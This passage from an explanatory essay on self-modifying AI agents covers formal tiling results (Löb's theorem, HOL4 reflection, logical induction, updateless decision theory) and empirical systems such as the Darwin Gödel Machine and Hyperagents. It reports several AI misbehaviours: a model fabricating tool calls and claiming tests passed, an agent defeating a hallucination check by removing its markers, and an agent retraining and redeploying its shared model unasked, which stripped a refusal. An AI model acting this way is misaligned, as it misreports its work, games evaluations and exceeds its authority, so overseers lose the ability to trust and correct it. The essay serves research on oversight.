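Software can already carry out some of this reasoning. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) worked with HOL4, a proof assistant based on higher-order logic (HOL). A proof assistant helps people write formal proofs and checks every step. They wanted HOL4 to prove statements of the form "if HOL proves A, then A".

Fallenstein and Kumar started from an earlier description of higher-order logic (HOL) inside the theorem prover HOL4. This described logic, called inner HOL, came with a proof that its theorems are true in all its models, which are the interpretations that make its axioms true. Their program takes a statement A and builds a model in which the inner copy of A means the same as A itself. If inner HOL proves the copy, the copy is true in this model, and so A is true. The program has about 1,800 lines of code and about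 1,000 lines of supporting proof script.

This does not contradict Gödel's theorem, because the proof assumes that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists and inner HOL cannot use that assumption. Using this method repeatedly would produce another chain of weaker and weaker theories.

Fallenstein and Kumar therefore built a version that works for repeated updates. Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself with a new version. If the update mechanism has to stay the same, one proof that its checker is reliable is enough. If updates can change the mechanism too, each new version v needs a proof of this statement:

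*For every t, if there are t inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the last, then v and the versions it permits stay safe for t updates.*

HOL4 can prove that if such a proof exists and there are t + 1 of these cardinals, v stays safe for t updates. Installing v is itself an update, so the present version stays safe for t + 1 updates under the same assumption. This result has the same form as the original requirement, and each new version can repeat the argument. Here t serves the same purpose as k in the parametric construction.

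The guarantee for every t requires arbitrarily long series of inaccessible cardinals. Fallenstein and Kumar note that this would follow from the existence of a *Mahlo cardinal*, a stronger assumption that set theorists also use. An operating system's safety would then depend on an assumption about infinite sets that ZFC cannot prove.

HOL4 ran the program and checked the resulting theorems, but no operating system or other agent rewrote itself. Fallenstein and Kumar left a self-modifying, self-verifying system to future work. The closest working example they cite is Milawa, a theorem prover that can replace its entire proof checker. It first requires a proof that the old checker could have proved everything the new one can, so a replacement can make Milawa faster but can't expand the set of theorems it can prove. Fallenstein and Kumar suggest that an extensible version of HOL could instead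 require a proof that the new checker is sound, which would allow it to become stronger.

### The repairs compared

| Repair | What it permits | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker theory for each successor | Full trust in the successor's proofs | A fixed number of rewrites, with fewer provable statements after each |
| Endless sequence with conditional axioms | Unlimited rewrites for goals such as "nothing forbidden happens before step t", and for discounted utility | A computable world, and no trust in the successor's other proofs |
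| Parametric theory | Unlimited rewrites for similar goals, using one theory | The agent cannot know how many steps its guarantee covers |
| Assertibility | Acting on an assistant's proofs without checking them | Some code must stay fixed, or agents may pass a task on forever |
| Logics without positive introspection | Belief that avoids Löb's theorem | Not available to proof-based agents, and the knower paradox remains |
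| Reflection in HOL4 | Computer-checked reasoning about repeated updates | Very large cardinals, and no self-modifying system so far |

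## Does reasoning with probabilities avoid the problem?

An agent that acts on degrees of belief only has to consider its successor's conclusions likely enough to act on, rather than prove them true. Löb's theorem does not apply to such agents in its usual form, but sentences that refer to an agent's own beliefs still cause problems, and an agent that trusts its successor's beliefs may not trust the successor's actions.

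### Löb's theorem for degrees of belief

In 2013, Stuart Armstrong asked whether Löb's theorem has a counterpart for a system that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements. With a threshold of 0.9, the counterpart would be:

*If the system proves "if I give A a probability of at least 0.9, then A", it proves A.*

Armstrong found a counterexample, in which A is "0 = 1":

1. The system can prove that 0 = 1 is false, so it can also prove that it gives "0 ≠ 1" a probability above 0.9.
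2. It knows that its probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1. It can therefore prove that it gives "0 = 1" a probability below 0.9.
3. The statement "if I give 0 = 1 a probability of at least 0.9, then 0 = 1" has a false first half, so it is true, and the system can prove it.
4. The system does not prove that 0 = 1.

Step 2 does not work in an ordinary theory. The theory can prove that 0 ≠ 1, but this does not rule out a proof that 0 = 1, because an inconsistent theory proves both.

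The usual proof of Löb's theorem also fails. It relies on the fact that a theory that proves A can also prove that it proves A. A system that gives A a probability of at least 0.9 can be sure only that this probability is at least 0.9 − b, where b can be any positive number, however small. The proof would work if b could be 0.

Demski and colleagues note that Armstrong did not show that probabilistic agents tile. The counterexample concerns a statement the system can already refute, but an agent needs to trust its successor about questions that are still open.

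### Why a system cannot know its own beliefs exactly

Armstrong built on a result from a month earlier by Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presents their result as a loophole in a 1936 theorem by Alfred Tarski, which states that no sufficiently expressive language can define truth for its own sentences. A language that could do so would contain the liar sentence, "this sentence is not true", which is true exactly when it is false.

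Logicians often respond by treating some sentences as neither true nor false, but this also leaves many harmless sentences about the system itself undefined. Christiano's group instead gave every sentence a probability. The probabilities have to be *coherent*: a tautology gets 1, a contradiction gets 0, and the probability of A is the sum of the probabilities of "A and B" and "A and not B".

Write P(A) for the probability that the system gives to A. Exact self-knowledge would mean that whenever P(A) has some value, the system is certain that it has that value. This is impossible because of a sentence G that states "P(G) is less than 1":

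1. If P(G) is less than 1, the system is certain of this. That is what G states, so P(G) is 1.
2. If P(G) is 1, the system is certain of this. It is then certain that G is false, so P(G) is 0.

The group therefore required only approximate self-knowledge. For all fractions a and b:

*If a < P(A) < b, the system is certain that a < P(A) < b.*

Now P(G) can be 1. The system is certain that P(G) is greater than 0.999, greater than 0.999999 and so on, but not that P(G) is exactly 1, so step 2 fails.

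The system gives a probability of exactly 0.3 to the sentence "The system gives this sentence a probability below 0.3." It is certain that this probability is between 0.2999 and 0.3001, and it assigns a 0.3 chance that the probability is below 0.3.

Christiano's group proved that probabilities with this property exist. They argued that the approximation is a minor drawback, since people already have to treat most meaningful statements as uncertain. But the proof uses a fixed-point theorem, which shows that a solution exists without giving a way to compute it.

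The system also cannot fully believe the principle it obeys. It can be certain that its probabilities are coherent. But *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows that it must give a probability of 0 to the claim that they are coherent *and* obey a version of the principle stated in its own language. G can be used to show why:

1. P(G) is 1, so the system is certain that P(G) is less than 1.
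2. If P(G) is less than 1, some fraction b lies between P(G) and 1. By the principle, the system is then certain that P(G) is less than b.
3. If P(G) is less than b, G is true. By coherence, the system is therefore certain of G, and P(G) is 1.
4. This contradicts what the system is certain of in step 1, so it has to reject the combined claim.

### How procrastination returns

The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* reports that many of the obstacles from Gödel's work carry over straightforwardly to early probabilistic logics. Fallenstein showed in 2014 that the procrastination paradox is one of them.

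In a simple version, an endless series of agents share the probabilities that Christiano's group described. Each agent presses the button only if it gives a probability below 0.99 to "a later agent will press it". One can then show that this probability is never below 0.99:

1. Suppose that at step n, the probability that a later agent will press the button is below 0.99.
2. The probability that an agent after step n + 1 will press it cannot be higher, so it is also below 0.99.
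3. By the approximate principle, the system is certain of this. It is therefore certain that the agent at step n + 1 will press the button.
4. That agent comes after step n, so the probability in step 1 is 1, which is a contradiction.

Every agent is therefore at least 99 per cent confident that a later one will press the button, and none of them presses it.

*Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* helps explain how the system can be so wrong. The system assigns probability 1 to P(G) being less than 1, and also to the gap being less than 1/10, less than 1/100, and so on. No ordinary positive number is that small, so the system must assign probability 0 to the ordinary whole numbers being the only ones, and probability 1 to there being infinitely large ones too. When it predicts that the button will be pressed at some later step, the number of that step can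 be infinitely large, so no agent ever reaches it.

### Trusting beliefs that come later

Coherent probabilities are also unrealistic because they require the system to know every logical consequence of what it believes. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* describes a box containing a complicated machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. A person might know exactly how the machine works and still not know which chute the ball will land in, because the calculation takes too long. Researchers call this *logical uncertainty*. An agent is in the same position when it has its successor's full code but no time to work out what the code will do.

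In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published *logical induction*, a theory of this kind of uncertainty. A logical inductor is a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them every day as it calculates. One can treat the probabilities as prices, so that a contract paying $1 if a statement A is true costs P(A) dollars. The defining requirement is that no efficient trading program can make unlimited profits at these prices while risking only a limited amount.

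Logical induction relaxes the classical argument that people should obey the laws of probability because anyone who breaks them will accept some set of bets that is sure to lose money. Demski and colleagues explain that this argument assumes the bookmaker knows exactly as much as the bettor. That assumption is hard to apply when one of them has simply calculated for longer. Logical induction therefore rules out only the losing bets that are easy to find.

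Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors come to trust their later beliefs. In the long run, an inductor's probability for a statement matches the average of the probabilities it expects to have later. It also satisfies a *self-trust* condition, which for any threshold p is roughly:

*P today(A, given that P later(A) is above p) ≥ p*

The threshold has to be slightly blurred, so that later probabilities very close to p count only in part. A sharp threshold would fail on the same kind of self-referential sentence as before. Suppose A states "the rational probability of this sentence is below 0.3". Someone who learns that its rational probability is exactly 0.3 should conclude that A is false rather than give it a probability of 0.3. Schechter, in *A Liar-Like Paradox for Rational Reflection Principles*, derives a similar paradox from much weaker assumptions. Avoiding that paradox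 requires giving up either very weak reflection principles or some other highly plausible principle of logic or probability.

Self-trust can do some of the work that the Löbian obstacle prevents proofs from doing. Suppose the parcel robot's old routine is worth 80, and a new one is worth 100 if it never jams and 0 if it does. The robot has the new routine's code but has not finished analysing it, and gives a probability of 0.7 that it never jams. Installing it today is worth 70, so the robot should keep the old routine for now. It expects one of two results from tomorrow's analysis:

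| Tomorrow's probability that the routine never jams | Chance of this result | What tomorrow's robot will do | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.6 | Install the new routine | 95 |
| 0.325 | 0.4 | Keep the old routine | 80 |

The two probabilities average 0.7, as they should. Leaving the decision to tomorrow's robot is worth 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 80 = 89, which is better than either option today. The value of 95 depends on self-trust, which lets today's robot be 95 per cent confident if tomorrow's robot is.

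The robot reaches this conclusion without knowing what tomorrow's robot will decide, so it satisfies the Vingean principle. Similarly, the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue could not predict its moves. If they could, they would have been able to play world-class chess themselves. But they understood the code well enough to know that Deep Blue chose its moves in order to win.

Garrabrant and colleagues' guarantees hold only in the long run, and they do not specify how long a particular inductor will take to become trustworthy about a particular question. Trusting probabilities also lets risk build up over many rewrites, which Yudkowsky wanted to prevent by using proofs.

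### Estimates that new arguments can overturn

In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) propose another alternative to proof, called a *heuristic estimator*. It would take a statement and a set of arguments about it, and always return a best guess. A program that checks proofs classifies a statement as proved, disproved or still unknown.

Their main example is the number of *twin primes*, pairs of primes that differ by 2. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If the events "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, there would be about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N, or about 5,200 up to a million. The known connections between the two events raise this estimate by about 30 per cent. For example, if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd and so more likely to be prime.

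The same method predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1. This is wrong, because one number in every such pair is even, and 2 is the only even prime. The estimate is *defeasible*, meaning that a new argument can overturn it completely, even if the estimate was a probability of 1.

Löb's theorem concerns proofs, which no later argument can overturn, so it does not seem to apply to estimates that can be revised in light of new arguments. An agent might presume that its successor's estimates are accurate except where it finds a reason to doubt them, such as a sentence that refers to the successor's own estimate.

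Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a suitable estimator should have, including respecting proofs and ignoring irrelevant arguments, but they know of no estimator with all six. They also do not expect every valid argument to improve an estimate, so an agent that studied a rewrite for longer could end up with a less accurate estimate of its merits. The probabilities do not include the chance that a new argument will overturn them, and that chance may be the most important consideration for a rewrite the agent cannot undo.

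### When accurate beliefs are not enough

An agent can trust its later self's beliefs and still want to change what that self will do. In a problem called *counterfactual mugging*, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads.

Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. After heads, an agent that updates on what it has seen can only lose $10 by paying, so it refuses. It can foresee this refusal before the toss and would rewrite itself to make sure it pays, even though none of its beliefs are mistaken at any point.

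*Understanding Trust*, by Demski and colleagues, therefore defines trust in terms of modification. An agent at one moment trusts an agent at another if, given the opportunity, the first would not prefer to modify the second. Whether it trusts the other agent depends on which modifications are available. A design tiles if the agent at earlier moments trusts the agent at later ones. The definition also applies between people and AI systems. An AI system that trusted people in this sense would not want to interfere with their decisions, including a decision to shut it down.

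Demski and colleagues study agents that use updateless decision theory (UDT). Such an agent still judges by what seemed best before the toss, so it pays the $10 and doesn't need to rewrite itself.

### The effective policy and the fairness assumption

Demski and colleagues compare agents that modify themselves with agents that do not. They treat a policy as a table with one action for each possible observation. Some actions are self-modifications, which replace other entries in the table. Every self-modification has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but changes no entries. For example, a robot that can alter its circuits with a soldering iron can also pretend to alter them.

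The *effective policy* replaces each self-modification with its twin and writes the resulting changes directly into the table, repeating this until no self-modifications are left. For the parcel robot, it might look like this:

| Observation | Original policy | Effective policy |
|---|---|---|
| No parcels yet | Solder the gripper so that it moves slowly for fragile parcels | Pretend to solder |
| Fragile parcel | Move quickly | Move slowly |
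| Sturdy parcel | Move quickly | Move quickly |

Both policies lead to the same outward behaviour. The method requires every policy to have exactly one effective policy, which rules out endless loops of self-modification. It also requires self-modifications to work every time.

The *fairness assumption* is that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. An environment can punish an agent for walking east, because the agent could walk somewhere else, but it can't punish an agent for being written in C++ instead of Python. Some assumption of this kind is necessary, since an environment could otherwise punish agents just for leaving themselves unmodified.

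Unlike Everitt and colleagues' model, this one allows other agents to respond to what the agent *would* do. In Omohundro's example, an agent changes its utility function to make its threats of retaliation credible. An agent using UDT can make retaliation part of its policy from the start, so if others can predict its policy, it doesn't need to change its utility function.

But under the fairness assumption, two programs that always give the same responses are equally good, even if one needs ten times as much computing power. This leaves out one of the most common reasons for rewriting software, which is to make it more efficient. The theorems therefore do not cover a Gödel machine that rewrites its proof searcher only to make it faster.

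### Choosing a whole policy at once

One version of UDT, called UDT 1.1, compares all possible policies and adopts the one with the highest expected utility. Demski and colleagues' proof that it gains nothing by modifying itself is very short:

1. Take any policy that includes self-modification.
2. Its effective policy leads to the same outward behaviour, so by the fairness assumption it has the same expected utility.
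3. The effective policy contains no self-modification, and the agent could have chosen it.
4. No self-modifying policy is therefore strictly better than every policy without self-modification.

The agent may still modify itself when modifying and not modifying are equally good. Like Everitt and colleagues' theorem about realistic agents, this result is close to a tautology, since the agent has already chosen the best action in every situation.

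Demski and colleagues are not satisfied with it for a similar reason. The agent makes all its decisions in one calculation, so no part of it has to trust a decision that another part makes later. A powerful agent could not work this way, because with 10 possible actions for each of 100 observations, it would have to compare 10¹⁰⁰ policies. Real agents have to do new thinking in new situations, and the Vingean principle requires a theory of trust to allow for this.

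### Choosing one action at a time

The other version, UDT 1.0, chooses an action only for the observation it has just made. It still evaluates that action using its original beliefs. This is more realistic, but the agent can fail to coordinate with itself.

Suppose an experimenter asks the agent twice to press a red or a green button, erasing its memory of the first choice and telling it each time which choice it is facing. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the probability that it presses red the other time is q, pressing red is worth 5q dollars and pressing green is worth 10(1 − q), so it will press red whenever q is greater than 2/3. An agent that would press red both times for this reason could get $5 more by pressing green the first time and rewriting itself to press green the second time.

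Demski and colleagues rule out such cases with a *coordination assumption*: if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, the agent must judge each action in that policy to be at least as good as the one it would actually take. The proof then goes by contradiction:

1. Suppose that after some observation, the agent strictly prefers a self-modification to every ordinary action.
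2. By the fairness assumption, its effective policy is as good overall as its actual policy.
3. By the coordination assumption, the agent must judge the action in the effective policy to be at least as good as the self-modification.
4. That action is an ordinary one, which contradicts step 1.

Demski and colleagues find this proof unsatisfying too, because the agent trusts itself only as a result of their assumption that it approves of its own decisions, not because of how it makes them. They call this coordination assumption "bold and unjustifiable".

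They therefore prove a further theorem in which the agent reasons about its own decision procedure. It knows that its later self will use UDT 1.0, but does not have to know which action its later self will choose. Each self-modification can change only one entry in the policy, and the new entry cannot be another self-modification. The argument compares pairs of actions, one now and one later:

1. A self-modification is worth the same as pretending to modify the later self and having the later self take the intended action anyway.
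2. This is a pair of actions whose first member is ordinary, so it is worth no more than the best such pair.
3. The best pair is worth no more than the best ordinary action now, given that the later self takes *whichever action belongs to the best pair*.
4. The agent is certain that its later self's decision procedure will choose that action, so this condition adds nothing to what it already knows.
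5. The self-modification is therefore worth no more than the best ordinary action.

This comes closer to satisfying the Vingean principle, but steps 3 and 4 need strong assumptions. Step 3 requires the agent to value its later self's choice at least as highly as the best choice it could name now. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and consider it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. Step 4 is another coordination assumption, which excludes cases like the two buttons.

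The theorem also relies on an agent that can estimate its own estimates. Christiano's group described a system that could do this without contradiction, but the system cannot be computed. Demski and colleagues present all their theorems as preliminary sketches.

### What a realistic theorem would need

Demski and colleagues would like to replace the idealised beliefs in these theorems with something like a logical inductor. But logical induction is a theory of belief and does not specify how to act. Combining it with updateless decision theory (UDT) is difficult because UDT relies on the agent's original beliefs, and a logical inductor's early probabilities can be almost anything.

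The agent would therefore need to use the results of its later calculations whenever that was an advantage. In a variation of counterfactual mugging, the coin has an unknown bias and the agent first sees some practice tosses. Whether it should use them depends on the predictor:

- If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses, the agent should pay when it thinks the probability of heads is below 10/11.
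- If the predictor averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should always pay.

UDT 1.1 gets both cases right when the evidence comes from observation, but nobody yet knows how to get the same behaviour when it comes from the agent's own calculations.

It is not clear what should count as an observation in that case. The agent's beliefs change as it thinks, so Demski and colleagues treat its entire set of beliefs as the observation. But at any time, a logical inductor has assigned probabilities to only a finite number of statements. A statement listing all those probabilities is longer than any of these statements, so the inductor has not yet assigned it a probability. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified version, *Bayesian logical induction*, that gives the inductor reasonable beliefs about such long statements.

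The agent also needs sensible beliefs about what would happen if it took each action. Demski and colleagues conjecture that a few further conditions would be enough for a tiling theorem. For example, an agent that believes a general claim should also believe its individual cases, even when they are very long statements. In an earlier attempt in 2023, Demski and Martín Soto produced a version of UDT, but it did not lead to a tiling theorem, and Demski and colleagues do not consider it very good.

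They expect some restrictions on self-modification to remain even in the most realistic theorems. An agent that learns from experience cannot find out whether a permanent change to itself was a good idea, because it will never have seen all the consequences.

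## What happens when present-day agents modify themselves?

Present-day agents that modify themselves make a change in a copy, run the copy on a set of tasks and look at the score. They rarely try to prove that the change is good. The test, benchmark or judge used to decide whether to keep the change is called the *evaluator*. It takes the place of the Gödel machine's proof searcher.

Most of these agents combine a language model with an ordinary program called a *scaffold*. The scaffold writes the model's prompts, runs its tools, stores its notes and determines whether to retry after a failure. An agent that can program can rewrite its scaffold without training the model, so many self-modifying agents change only the scaffold and not the model's weights.

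### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, dropped the requirement to prove that a change is beneficial. They consider such proofs impossible in practice because a change's value depends on how a particular model responds to it. For example, a tool for running tests ought to help a coding agent, but a tool that suits one setup may confuse an agent working in another.

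Their system starts with a single coding agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. The agent has one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting files. The system then repeats these steps:

1. It chooses a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A fixed prompt gives a language model the parent's code and the record of a task the parent attempted, and asks for one improvement to the agent's general coding ability.
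3. The parent makes this improvement in a copy of its own code.
4. The copy attempts tasks from a coding benchmark.
5. If the copy runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score. Otherwise the system discards it.

A copy doesn't have to beat its parent to join the archive. Its score affects only how often the system will choose it as a parent later. *Hyperagents*, which uses a similar selection method, gives the formula. An agent with a score of a and n working children gets the weight

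w = 1/(1 + n) × 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − m)))

where m is the average of the three best scores in the archive. The probability of choosing an agent is proportional to its weight. Suppose m is 0.45. An agent that solves 50 per cent of its tasks and already has nine children gets a weight of 0.062. An agent that solves only 30 per cent and has no children gets 0.182, so the system is almost three times as likely to choose the weaker one.

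This lets the system get past changes that look bad at first. In one run, two of the best agent's ancestors, at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. If the system had accepted only immediate improvements, it would have abandoned that lineage.

### How much the agents improved

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 iterations each on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python software projects, and Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The share of tasks solved rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench and from 14 to 38 per cent on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the run. The language model stayed the same throughout each run, so the gains came from changes to the scaffold. Newer models solve far more of these tasks.

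Some of those changes were simple. The agents swapped the tool that overwrote whole files for one that could replace a single piece of text. They also began to make several attempts at each task and use a second call to a language model to pick the best.

The winning agents' scores are probably a little too high, because the system selects for luck as well as ability. If ten agents each have a 40 per cent chance of solving any task, and each attempts 60 tasks, the best of them will typically score about 50 per cent. With 200 tasks, the best will score about 45 per cent. Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by testing the most promising SWE-bench agents on 200 tasks. They also ran the best Polyglot agent on the full benchmark, where it solved 30.7 per cent of tasks, down from 38 per cent. The starting agent solved 14.2 per cent, almost the same as its earlier score, so much of the improvement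 was real.

The prompt that asks for improvements includes the benchmark's private tests for the task, which the agents cannot see while they work. This could have produced agents that did well only on that benchmark. But when Zhang and colleagues gave the best SWE-bench agent a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5 per cent of the tasks, while the original scaffold solved 19 per cent with the same model. The agent also solved 28.9 per cent of the tasks in Polyglot, a benchmark not used to develop it. The best Polyglot agent improved less on SWE-bench, where it solved 24.5 per cent.

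To test whether self-modification mattered, Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the original agent made every change. This version improved early, but its progress soon slowed. A version that kept only the latest working agent also did worse than the full system, because one poor change made later improvements harder.

### A benchmark in place of a proof

The approval procedure in the Darwin Gödel Machine works very differently from the one in Schmidhuber's design:

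| | Gödel machine | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for a rewrite | A proof of the target theorem | Performance on coding tasks |
| What the comparison covers | All later consequences, including later rewrites | How one version performs on the tasks tested |
| After a bad rewrite | The old software may be gone | Earlier versions remain in the archive |
| Can the system rewrite the approval procedure? | Yes, with a proof | No |

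The evaluator accepts useful changes that nobody could prove useful, and the archive limits the damage from mistakes. But a score measures only what an agent can do now, so an agent might score well and still be poor at producing better successors.

Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at improving itself, since both involve editing code. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, one of several related systems in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), instead guides its search by how productive an agent's *clade* is, meaning the agent and all its descendants. This is closer to the target theorem, which also counts the results of later rewrites. But an agent's existing descendants are only a sample of those it might produce.

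Other agents follow the same general approach without such an archive. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison let an agent edit its own code, and its score on part of SWE-bench rose from 17 to 53 per cent. Live-SWE-agent, which the survey also covers, changes its scaffold, especially its tools, while working on a software problem.

### An agent that defeated a check on itself

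A fixed evaluator can still give the wrong answer if the agent controls the evidence the evaluator uses. Zhang and colleagues found a clear case when they asked the Darwin Gödel Machine to correct a fault in its agents.

When its input was very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote text that looked like a tool call and its result without calling any tool. In one log, it reported that six software tests had passed, though it had not run them. To detect this, the scaffold added special markers to its record of every real tool call. A model that imitated those records would copy the markers into its own text, where a separate program could find them.

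Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. An agent could earn up to 1 point per task for avoiding fabricated tool calls, and another point if it then used a tool in every call to the model. Its score was the average over the three tasks, so the maximum was 2.

After 150 iterations, two agents stood out. One scored 1.67, and its lineage included honest attempts to fix the problem, such as removing fabricated tool calls from the model's text. The other scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications. Its parent had changed the scaffold to record tool calls in a format without the markers. The model then had no markers to copy, so the program found none, even though the fabrication problem remained.

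The agents had instructions not to change the markers, and they could not see the code that checked for them. Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of gaming was more common when the agents could see that code. Still, the case shows that an agent can defeat a check without knowing how it works. A system that tries many changes and selects for high scores will also select for any change that happens to disable the check.

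This agent changed only the information that went into the scoring rule, not the rule itself. That is closer to using Ring and Orseau's delusion box, which lets an agent rewrite its own observations, than to what a hedonistic agent does when it replaces its utility function with one that assigns higher utility. To prevent the change, the researchers would have had to put both the record of tool calls and the program that checked it outside the agent's control.

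They discovered the problem because the archive kept every change to the code, which let them examine how the agent had earned its score. Checking this becomes harder as the changes become larger and more numerous.

### Agents that rewrite the procedure for improving themselves

The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot change the prompt that asks for improvements. This suits coding agents, because getting better at coding helps them edit their own code, but an agent that got better at writing poetry, for example, would not get better at editing its code. *Hyperagents*, by a team that includes two of the Darwin Gödel Machine researchers, therefore lets agents rewrite that part of the system too.

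A *hyperagent* is a single program made up of a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which modifies both agents. The first meta agent has very little built-in guidance on how to improve anything. It receives the location of the code, the earlier test results, the number of iterations left and an instruction to modify any part of the code.

The researchers tested hyperagents on two tasks at once. One was to predict whether AI conferences had accepted or rejected particular papers. The other was to write a reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. During development, the robot had to learn to walk forward. In the final test, the agent had to write a new reward function that made the robot raise its body as high as possible. The median test scores over five runs of 100 iterations were:

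| Version | Paper decisions | Robot training |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0 | 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by hand to these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0 | 0.116 |
| Full hyperagent system | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The hyperagents scored slightly higher than the system that people had adapted by hand, but the differences were not statistically significant. On coding, they improved about as much as the original Darwin Gödel Machine, going from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent on the full Polyglot benchmark.

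The zeros for paper decisions make the improvement look larger than it was. The starting agent scored 0 because it answered in the wrong format, and some of the early progress came from fixing the format. With only five runs, the median can also be 0 even if a few runs succeeded.

In another experiment, the researchers tested whether hyperagents had learned anything general about improvement. They had meta agents from the earlier runs develop a task agent for a new job, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. The meta agents could not change during this test. Over 50 iterations, the original meta agent produced a median improvement of 0, compared with 0.630 for the experienced hyperagents. Almost all the benefit came from the improvement procedure, since transferring only the meta agent gave an improvement of 0.620, while transferring only the task agent gave 0.100.

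This is good evidence that an agent can become better at improving agents, though the starting score was again 0 partly because of formatting errors. It is much weaker evidence that improvement speeds up over time. When the whole system ran for 200 iterations, earlier experience led to faster progress at first, but the experienced hyperagents' final score of 0.640 was not significantly different from the 0.610 that new ones reached.

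The experienced hyperagents had written code to track their scores over time and store notes for later versions. According to the notes from one run, an agent was judging papers with 61 per cent accuracy and accepting 53 per cent of them. Two generations later, accuracy had fallen to 52 per cent and the agent was accepting 94 per cent. The notes listed over-correction as the cause, and the next version added explicit grounds for rejection and a rule to reject borderline papers.

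Hyperagents still cannot rewrite the evaluator, the task data, the language model or the number of iterations. In the main experiments, they also could not change the method for choosing parents, though they could in a preliminary experiment. The researchers fixed these parts for safety, to prevent agents from gaming the evaluation and to keep the runs comparable.

In a Gödel machine, the proof searcher both finds a rewrite and proves that it is good, and the machine can replace all of the searcher's code. In the hyperagent system, agents control how they find changes, but an outside evaluator scores the results. If a hyperagent adopts a bad way of proposing changes, its descendants get low scores and the system can return to another branch of the archive. The system would lose this protection if agents could also make the evaluator more lenient.

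The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing them. It finds no proof yet of unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement. It names the quality of feedback and independent testing as two of the main constraints, which fits the results from both of Zhang's projects.

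### An agent that replaced its own model

In these experiments, researchers set out to build self-modifying agents and kept the language model fixed. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, a September 2026 study by the AI security company Irregular, describes a coding agent that changed its own model while doing ordinary work, without any instruction to train or replace a model.

Irregular used an *open-weights model*, which anyone can download, run and retrain. One copy powered the coding agent, and another powered an application that the agent had to maintain. Both loaded their weights from the same source. A company that runs its own models could plausibly use this setup, because reusing one capable model is simpler than maintaining several.

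The application translated ordinary requests into commands in *kelp*, a query language that Irregular had invented for the experiment. A user might ask, for example, for a new column containing each rating minus 1.09. The application initially scored 0 per cent on a separate set of test queries.

Irregular told the agent that users were getting incorrect answers and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. The agent had access to the application's code, local tests, training tools and the model's weights, and it could deploy a new version. It identified the shared model as the cause, trained it further and replaced the version used by both the application and future coding agents. It could have tried to fix the problem in the application instead, perhaps by adding the rules of kelp to the prompt.

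Several conditions affected how often agents chose this kind of repair:

- Access to the weights and training tools made agents more likely to propose retraining.
- A clear way to fix the application itself made them less likely to propose it.
- More capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested training.

Agents proposed retraining more reliably than they completed it, because a full update required them to prepare the data, train the model and deploy the result. As models improve, more retraining attempts will probably succeed unless the people running these systems restrict access.

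The agent that carried out the update created a successor, since the next coding agent to start would use the new model, but it did not change its own weights while it was running. Whether this counts as self-modification depends on where Koch's boundary around the system is drawn. For the system's owner, it matters most that repairing one application changed every program using the shared model.

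The changes also affected more than the application that needed repair. Irregular showed that a retrained model could absorb sensitive information and reproduce it later without access to the original source. In another demonstration, self-modification removed a refusal the model had learned.

Everitt and colleagues' ignorant agent would see no harm in such an update, because it predicts the future as if it will keep its current policy. The experiment does not show that the coding agent reasoned this way. It may have overlooked the effect on its successors, or considered that effect and judged the repair worthwhile. But the agent had no particular reason, from an instruction to fix the application, to protect the rest of the model's behaviour.

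The approval procedure was also much weaker than in the Darwin Gödel Machine, where an outside program tested each copy and the old versions stayed in the archive. This agent could choose the training data, test the new model and deploy it. Even an accurate test of kelp queries would not have measured whether the model disclosed private information or refused the same requests as before.

Irregular recommends deciding separately whether an agent may modify the model at all and whether a particular new model is fit to use. A company may be willing to let an agent train experimental models, and also to let it deploy routine software updates. But an agent with both permissions can replace the company's shared model, even if nobody meant to authorise that.

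Researchers are also exploring ways for models to deliberately change their own weights. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) includes experiments in which a model repairs a damaged copy of itself. If such methods become reliable, weight changes could become as ordinary as scaffold changes.

### Losing safeguards without retraining

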